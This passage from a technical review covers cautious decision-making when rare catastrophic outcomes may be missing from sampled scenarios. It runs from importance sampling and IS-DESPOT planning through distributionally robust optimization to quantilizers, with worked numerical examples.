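Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that the proposal is optimal only for many draws. The error of a self-normalized estimate has two parts, variance and squared bias. The squared bias shrinks faster as the number of draws N grows, so ignoring it is reasonable when N is large, but the theory is supposed to explain decisions made with only a few. Writing d for the distance of an outcome's utility from the mean, they propose

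q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × |d| × √(1 + 1/(|d|√N))

With one draw, the square root is 1.005 for an outcome 100 away from the mean and about 10 for an outcome 0.01 away. Extreme outcomes therefore keep nearly the same importance as in the original theory, while outcomes near the mean get more. As N grows, the two proposals converge. With the same utility functions, the new proposal reproduced some patterns in people's risk preferences that the original did not.

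The correction has its own weakness, because it minimizes an upper bound on the error and its proof requires a condition that depends on the units of utility. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 changes no decision, but it moves the corrected proposal distribution closer to the original. The two sides disagree about how often to imagine ordinary outcomes, but both recommend over-representing catastrophes.

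### Planning with rare events

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds importance sampling to DESPOT, the planner from the previous section that chooses a policy on sampled scenarios. The new version, IS-DESPOT, keeps the penalty on policy size but draws the scenarios from a proposal that favours rare, critical events. It then weights each payoff by the true probability of the events leading up to it, divided by their probability under the proposal.

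The best proposal for evaluating one policy from an uncertain starting state is

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the policy's total payoff from state θ. The variance matters because the planner doesn't know the expected payoff from a state and has to simulate it, so unpredictable states need more draws.

Their simplest test has a tiger behind one of two doors, with probability 0.99 for the left and 0.01 for the right. Opening the right door when the tiger is there has a payoff of −10,000, and opening a door without the tiger has a payoff of 10. The agent can also listen, which has a payoff of −1 and gives the correct location 85% of the time. In practice runs, the mean payoff was 4.36 with variance 7.34 when the tiger was on the left, and −65.84 with variance 566,979 when it was on the right. For each location, the method squares the mean, adds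 the variance and takes the square root, which gives about 5.1 for the left and 756 for the right. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the two locations gives 5.1 and 7.6, so the proposal puts the tiger on the right in 60% of the scenarios.

IS-DESPOT was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, whereas ordinary DESPOT did not reach that level with 500. A direct calculation suggests that ordinary DESPOT often fails to sample the rare state that makes opening a door a bad choice. After the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the probability that it is on the right falls to 0.0018. Opening the right door still has an expected payoff of about −8, but 500 posterior draws have a 41% chance of including no scenario with the tiger behind it.

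The table gives average payoffs on all five test problems. The two versions of IS-DESPOT differ in whether they normalize the weights.

| Problem | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, unnormalized | IS-DESPOT, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Avoiding an aircraft collision | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Clearing landmines | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rock samples | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
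| Pac-Man variant | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

The first three problems contain rare events with large losses, and the landmine problem has about 10^49 states. Importance sampling made little difference on the rock problem, which contains no such events.

To build the proposals, Luo and colleagues ran ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times on each problem. They grouped states by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest mine, and estimated the mean and variance in each group. For the Pac-Man variant, they also hand-designed a proposal that made ghosts chase the player more often. It scored only 317.02, about the same as using no importance sampling. Making chases more likely was the right idea, and the learned proposal did so too, but by an amount that depended on the ghost's distance.

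They also tested the planner on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. They had too little driving data to learn a proposal, so they examined near-collisions from earlier runs and found three causes: pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, brakes that failed several times in a row, and pedestrians who walked straight into the vehicle. They then designed a proposal that made all three more common. In 15,000 simulated trials for each planner, the collision rate with this proposal was nearly four times lower than with ordinary DESPOT, and travel time was about the same.

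Raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the collision rate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary DESPOT was not sampling the critical events. If none of the sampled scenarios contains a collision, the size of the penalty does not affect the plan.

### Knowing where to look

In all these methods, someone or something has to locate the losses first. The vehicle's designers had near-collisions to study, and the rover's designers knew the possible faults. A formula such as q* usually doesn't remove this requirement. The agent needs only to evaluate payoffs to apply the formula, but it usually has to draw from q* by MCMC, and the chain may fail to find the region where the losses occur.

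In the power plant, the payoff difference is 10 at every safe temperature. Within the safe range, q* therefore has the same shape as the posterior and does not direct a Metropolis chain towards the critical temperature. Once a proposed step happens to land above that temperature, the chain will almost certainly accept it and then stay there for a long time. Until then, the agent sees only safe temperatures, just as it would with posterior draws. If the loss rose gradually, the chain could follow the increase.

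The number of actions also limits the method. Abbasnejad and colleagues assume a finite list and leave continuous actions to future work, but even a finite list can be too long for the method to help. The insurance example has 1,000 cells and 2^1,000 possible actions. By symmetry, the summed squared differences are the same in every cell, so q* is the posterior, and the agent would still insure the 368 or so empty cells.

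A proposal can also become wrong when the optimizer moves to a new action. Suppose the plant operator has 1,000 draws from the proposal that puts 99% of them above the critical temperature, and then considers a third option, running at reduced power. This option causes a large loss only in a range of low temperatures with posterior probability 0.01. A thousand posterior draws would include about ten from that range. The operator's draws include 0.1 on average, and 91% of the time they include none.

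Taking half of the draws from the posterior would reduce this chance to about 0.6%. More generally, if at least half of the draws come from the posterior, no importance weight can exceed 2, so finding any region takes at most twice as many draws on average as sampling from the posterior alone. To compute the weights, the operator needs both densities on the same scale, which may require separately estimating the constant that relates them.

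Luo and colleagues prove that a proposal designed for one policy also works for a similar one. The result holds if, in every state, neither the squared mean nor the variance of the new policy's payoff exceeds the old policy's by more than a small factor. They argue that this condition is reasonable for DESPOT because its search soon narrows to a few good policies.

Their aircraft example shows how this approach could fail. With five steps left before the aircraft reaches the obstacle's column, the learned proposal gives almost no importance to states in which the two are four or more rows apart, partly because the policy that generated the data steered away from collisions. A less careful policy might collide from some of those states, and the proposal would produce few scenarios that reveal those collisions.

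### Sampling actions and hypotheses together

One way to avoid a proposal tied to old actions is to let the action change during sampling. Muller (1998), in *Simulation Based Optimal Design*, reviews a method that treats the action as another random quantity. It requires utilities that are bounded and not negative. Once data are available, a simple version works as follows:

1. Start with an action a and a posterior draw θ.
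2. Propose another action a′, with moves in opposite directions equally likely, and take a new posterior draw θ′.
3. Move to the new pair with probability U(θ′, a′)/U(θ, a), or 1 if that is smaller. Otherwise, record the old pair again.

In the long run, the chain spends time on each action in proportion to its expected utility. Each proposal comes with a new draw, so the optimizer can't tailor its action to one fixed sample.

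The weakness is that the chain usually spends only slightly more time on good actions than on others. If two actions have expected utilities of 10 and 9, it spends 53% of its time on the better one. To fix this, Muller takes J independent draws for each proposed action and uses the product of their J utilities in step 3. The time spent on an action is then proportional to its expected utility raised to the power J. With J = 50, the chain spends 99.5% of its time on the better action. Averaging the J utilities would not have this effect, because the expectation of the average is still the expected utility.

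Muller estimates that the basic method, which fits a smooth surface to the simulated utilities, is feasible for up to about four decision variables. For larger problems, he suggests gradually increasing J until the sampled actions cluster tightly, then averaging them. This relies on similar actions having similar expected utilities. He cautions that none of the methods he reviews is general enough for routine use without adapting it to the problem.

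Rare losses still require many samples, because J must be large. Adding 1,000,000 to each of the power plant's payoffs makes them non-negative. Running then yields 1,000,000 at a safe temperature and 0 in a meltdown, while shutting down always yields 999,990. If the probability of a meltdown is 0.001, the expected utilities differ by only 0.1%. With J = 1,000, the chain spends 27% of its time on running, and reducing this to 1% requires a J of about 4,600. Each step then needs about 4,600 posterior draws, which include four or five meltdowns on average.

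The method also favours recording states with high payoffs, but finding hidden losses requires recording more of the states with low payoffs. While the chain is at "running", for example, the method never records a temperature above the critical value, because the payoff there is zero.

### Searching for bad hypotheses in turn

In alternating search, the agent chooses the best action on its current draws, looks for hypotheses under which that action does badly, adds them with suitable weights and chooses again. Luo and colleagues suggest a version of this for IS-DESPOT, in which each round uses the latest policy to learn a new proposal distribution and then uses that distribution to find a better policy. They did not test it, and they leave the question of convergence to future work.

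In the insurance example, the agent plans to insure the 368 cells where none of its 1,000 posterior draws landed. A proposal distribution based on the difference in payoff between this plan and insuring nothing puts 72% of its draws in those cells, so even a few draws are likely to reveal the plan's flaw.

But the agent then chooses again, and can exploit whatever the new draws missed. Suppose it takes 1,000 draws from the new proposal, pools them with the first 1,000, and weights each by the ratio of the posterior to the average of the two sampling densities. It will still insure about 154 cells, for an expected loss of 77. With 1,000 more posterior draws instead, about 135 cells would have been empty and the expected loss would have been 68. The targeted search does slightly worse than ordinary sampling here because the agent can move its losses to any cell that happens to have few draws.

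## Choosing cautiously from the samples at hand

An agent that doesn't know where its losses might lie can still be more careful with the draws it has. The simplest precaution is to score the chosen action again on fresh draws.

### Checking on fresh draws

In the 1,000-cell insurance problem, the plan that looked worth 184 scores about −184 on fresh draws. The agent can choose to insure nothing instead.

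Because the agent fixed its action before taking the fresh draws, the rule of three applies to the action's loss region, wherever that region is.

The check can't improve on that limit. When a meltdown has a probability of 0.0001 and a payoff of −20,000, running the plant usually passes a check on 1,000 draws. Even after a pass, the average loss could plausibly be as high as 60, while running safely gains 1. The operator would need about 60,000 draws without a meltdown to lower the plausible loss from 60 to 1.

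If draws are easy to generate, the check only adds computing time. If the number of draws is fixed, the check leaves the agent fewer for choosing. An insurer that chooses on 500 draws and checks on another 500 starts with a worse plan, which insures about 606 cells and has an expected utility of −303.

The selection effect returns if the agent uses the fresh draws to revise its plan, because those draws then become part of the sample used for choosing. Suppose the agent responds to the failed check by dropping every insured cell in which a fresh draw landed, then scores the revised plan on the same draws. About 135 cells remain, and the plan now scores 68 on both sets of draws, but its true expected utility is −68.

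Reusing the same draws does harm even if the agent learns only whether each plan passed. Suppose every candidate plan has its own loss region with probability 0.3%. Each has a 5% chance of passing a check on 1,000 draws, so by the 14th candidate there is an even chance that at least one has passed. If an agent may try up to 100 candidates on the same draws, it should conclude from a pass only that the loss region's probability is likely below 0.8%, rather than below 0.3%.

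### Correcting the estimate with a formula

An agent can also estimate the selection effect from the same draws it used to choose. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula for this that generalizes the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard correction for comparing statistical models. The results assume independent observations, so they also apply to independent posterior draws.

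The idea is that each draw pulls the chosen action towards whatever would have done well at that draw, and the agent then scores the action on the same draw. The correction multiplies the pull of each draw by the rate at which the payoff there changes with the action. If the action is a single unconstrained number chosen to maximize the sampled expected utility, the overestimate is about

(1/N) × (average squared slope of the payoff) / (curvature of the expected utility)

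Suppose the agent has to guess an unknown number θ and loses the square of its error. If θ has a posterior variance of 1, the squared slope of the loss averages 4 and the curvature is 2, so the correction is 2/N. A direct calculation gives the same result. The best guess on the sample is the mean of the draws, and its average loss is 1 − 1/N on those draws and 1 + 1/N under the full posterior. With 100 draws, the two losses are 0.99 and 1.01.

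Iyengar and colleagues prove that the error left after the correction shrinks faster than 1/N on average, and that the correction adds very little noise. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses an action using part of the sample and evaluates it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation makes actions look worse than they are because each choice uses only 80% of the sample. Leaving out one draw at a time avoids most of this bias but requires N extra optimizations.

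A test compared the methods on a problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, where the investor had to decide how cautious to be. The uncorrected estimates were too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic. The corrected estimates identified the best degree of caution.

The correction doesn't reduce utility by itself, because it changes the estimate and not the action. But it works only if expected utility curves smoothly around the chosen action. In the insurance problem, expected utility is linear in the amount of cover, so the curvature is zero and the formula fails. For linear problems, Iyengar and colleagues first add a smoothing term. The correction is also computed entirely from the draws, so a region with no draws contributes nothing to it.

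### Two ways to measure closeness

Distributionally robust choice makes the decision itself more cautious. Let P̂ be the sample distribution, which gives each of the N draws a probability of 1/N. The agent considers every distribution within some distance r of P̂, a set known as a ball of radius r. It finds each action's lowest expected utility over the ball, then takes the action with the highest worst case.

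The result depends on how the agent measures distance. One common choice is the KL divergence of Q from P̂,

Σ Q log(Q/P̂)

A KL ball around the empirical distribution contains only distributions that reweight the existing draws, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts probability elsewhere. Suppose one of the plant operator's 1,000 draws is above the critical temperature. With a radius of 0.003, the worst distribution in the ball raises the probability of a meltdown from 0.001 to about 0.0043. If no draw is above the critical temperature, that probability stays at zero for any radius, so the operator runs the plant.

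Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, point out that this ball leaves out many distributions that could have produced the sample. They reverse the divergence and use

Σ P̂ log(P̂/Q)

This sum runs only over the draws, so Q can give some probability to an empty region:

1. Let Q give the empty region a probability of m and share the rest equally among the draws, so that each has (1 − m)/N. (Sharing it unequally would only increase the divergence.)
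2. The ratio P̂/Q is then 1/(1 − m) at every draw, so the divergence is −log(1 − m).
3. This is at most r when m is at most 1 − e^(−r).

For r = 3/N, the largest possible m is about 3/N, which matches the rule of three. They match because the sample is e^(−Nr) times as likely under a distribution at distance r as under P̂, so a radius of 3/N includes every distribution under which the sample is at least 5% as likely as under P̂. For a Markov chain whose visits last c draws on average, the radius should be about 3c/N.

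With 1,000 safe draws and a radius of 0.003, the operator now allows for a meltdown probability of 0.003 and shuts the plant down. This caution can be expensive. If a shutdown costs 10 and a meltdown costs 1,000,000, the operator keeps shutting down until about 300,000 draws have all been safe. If the true probability of a meltdown is one in ten million, running the plant would cost only 0.1 on average, so each shutdown wastes 9.9.

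The operator also has to know how bad a meltdown would be. If the possible loss has no limit, any r above zero makes the worst case infinitely bad, because the ball includes distributions that put some probability on arbitrarily large losses.

### A guarantee against disappointment

Van Parys and colleagues define disappointment as the chance that the chosen action is truly worse than the agent predicted. With the plain sample average, even an action fixed in advance usually disappoints about half of the time, however many draws the agent takes. They ask instead for a chance that falls at least as fast as e^(−rN), whatever the true distribution. The reversed ball achieves this when θ has a finite number of possible values, d:

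1. If the exact posterior is in the ball, no action's worst case is higher than its true expected utility. The agent therefore can't be disappointed, whichever action it picks.
2. Disappointment thus requires a sample whose divergence from the exact posterior is greater than r.
3. N draws can produce at most (N + 1)^d different sample distributions, and each one that far away has a probability below e^(−rN). The chance of disappointment is therefore at most (N + 1)^d × e^(−rN).

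They also prove that if a continuous rule ever predicts a higher expected utility than the reversed ball does, its chance of disappointment falls more slowly than e^(−rN) for some true distribution.

When the draws cover every possible value of θ and r is small, this guarantee lowers the prediction below the sample average by about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the payoffs. For r = 3/N, this is about 2.4 standard errors.

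Liu and colleagues prove that a rule cannot meet the requirement for any positive r if its prediction never falls below the worst payoff among the draws. Suppose a rare region of probability p holds the only losses. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is below 1 − e^(−r), that probability falls more slowly than e^(−rN) as N grows.

The radius that recovers the rule of three is too small for an agent with many actions to choose from. In the insurance problem, a radius of 0.003 only lowers the predicted value of insuring the 368 empty cells from 184 to 181. The agent stops insuring them when the radius reaches about 0.2, and a ball typically has to have a radius of about 0.57 to contain the exact posterior.

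The formal guarantee requires a far larger radius. With 1,000 cells and 1,000 draws, the radius must be at least 6.9 to guarantee that the chance of disappointment is below 5%. At that radius, the worst distribution can put 99.9% of the probability on a single empty cell, so the agent judges each action almost entirely by its worst outcome. It makes the right choice in this problem, but it would also refuse nearly every worthwhile risk.

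### Continuous parameters

Another weakness of the reversed ball is that it can't contain the true posterior if that posterior is continuous. Every distribution in the ball gives the exact points the agent drew a total probability of at least e^(−r), but a continuous posterior gives them zero.

The agent is again offered a bet that the truth exactly equals one of the draws, with a payoff of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The worst-case expected payoff over the ball is 2e^(−r) − 1, which is positive for any r below log 2 (about 0.69), so the agent takes the bet and is certain to lose. Liu and colleagues construct an example with a continuous payoff function and one adjustable number in which the chosen action also disappoints with probability 1 for any r in this range.

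Using the Wasserstein distance instead avoids this. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If an empty region is at least a distance D from every draw, distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius η can give it a probability of up to η/D. For η = 0.01, this is 0.5% at a distance of 2 and 0.01% at a distance of 100.

If payoffs change by at most K per unit of distance, the worst case is at most Kη below the sample average. A meltdown is a sudden drop in payoff, so no such K exists, and the operator again needs a limit on the loss. A distant disaster gets little weight even when it is as likely as a nearby one.

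The ball also has to be large if θ has many dimensions. Liu and colleagues note that with more than two dimensions, the radius needed to contain a continuous distribution shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where d is now the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many draws.

Their own proposal combines the two kinds of ball in a smoothed divergence, which first lets the draws move by a small amount ε and then applies the reversed KL ball. If the parameter space is bounded, this restores the guarantee for all actions at once, however complicated the set of actions is.

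The number of draws needed depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the parameter space. In one version, up to a share ε of the probability can move anywhere, and the rest can move a distance of at most ε. With one parameter between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 draws, the bound gives 95% confidence at a radius of about 0.047. But the worst-case distribution can then put more than 20% of its probability on a disaster that appears in none of the draws. With five such parameters, the same radius would require over 50 million draws. A smaller ε makes the worst case less extreme but requires more draws.

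### Heavy-tailed gains

Occasional large gains can also mislead an agent, because one enormous payoff in the sample can make an action look far better than it is. Van Parys and Zwart (2026) study this problem in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* for payoffs that are never negative but can be arbitrarily large.

They find that subtracting a fixed margin from the sample average protects poorly against overestimates. For a Pareto payoff with a tail index of 3, ten times as many draws reduce the chance of an overestimate only by a factor of about 100, because one extreme draw can cancel the margin. The ordinary Wasserstein ball has the same weakness, since here it subtracts its radius from the average. Cutting off large payoffs works better, but it requires a known limit on a quantity such as the average squared payoff.

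The reversed KL ball needs no such information. Its estimate is the largest value, over all α ≥ 0, of

e^(−r) × G(α) − α

where G(α) is the geometric mean of the payoffs after adding α to each. Suppose 999 draws have a payoff of 1 and one has a payoff of 10,001, and let r = 0.003.

| Method | Estimated expected utility |
|---|---|
| Sample average | 11 |
| Sample average minus √(2r) standard deviations | −13 |
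| Reversed KL ball | 1.19 |

The one large gain increases the standard deviation so much that the penalty based on it pushes the estimate below every payoff in the sample. The estimate from the reversed ball stays close to the typical payoff.

For an action fixed in advance, Van Parys and Zwart prove that the chance of an overestimate is at most

(eλ log N + e²) × e^(−λ), where λ = rN

for any λ above 1. With 1,000 draws, a radius of about 0.008 keeps this below 5% for every distribution of non-negative payoffs. If r shrinks towards zero as N grows, the chance of underestimating by any given amount falls exponentially, at least as fast as it does for the plain average. They also show that for a broad class of heavy-tailed payoffs, no rule with the same guarantee can be noticeably less cautious when N is large.

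This protection also makes the agent undervalue rare gains that are real. If the payoff of 10,001 truly has a probability of 0.001, the action is worth 11, but the agent would give it up for a guaranteed payoff of 2.

The results depend on the floor at zero, which limits the possible loss in a region with no samples. Van Parys and Zwart leave open the case of payoffs with heavy tails in both directions, which they expect to require another assumption about the distribution. The guarantee therefore does not cover an insurer with unlimited losses.

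### Quantilization

All of these methods still choose the action with the highest score, even if they calculate the score more cautiously. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes giving up full optimization instead. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions that it trusts, such as the plans that experienced engineers would propose, and picks a fraction q:

1. Score the actions by sampled expected utility.
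2. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

For q = 0.01, the agent could sample 1,000 actions from the base distribution, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one of them at random.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the average of any kind of harm is at most 1/q times its average under the base. This bound holds even if every posterior draw missed the harmful region. The agent doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous or how large the losses could be, provided that the average harm under the base distribution is acceptably small.

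Suppose one in every 10,000 of the engineers' plans is harmful. Each harmful plan has a true payoff of −100 but scores above all the ordinary plans because its losses fall in an empty region. The ordinary plans' true payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent scores these plans accurately.

| Fraction q | Average payoff if the plan is harmless | Chance of a harmful plan | Overall average payoff |
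|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base distribution) | 0 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10% | −6.9 |
| Full optimization | – | 100% | −100 |

The agent gives up the difference in payoff between the best plan and an average plan in the top fraction. Among a million harmless plans, the best would have a payoff of about 4.9, compared with 1.8 for a typical choice at q = 0.1. A smaller q narrows this gap but weakens the protection, and the agent can't calculate the best q without an estimate of the harm under the base distribution.

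Quantilization fails if the base distribution is dangerous. If one engineer's plan in 100 were harmful, a q of 0.01 would give no protection, because the top 1% could consist entirely of harmful plans. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Choosing a complete ten-step plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trustworthy base distribution over whole plans.
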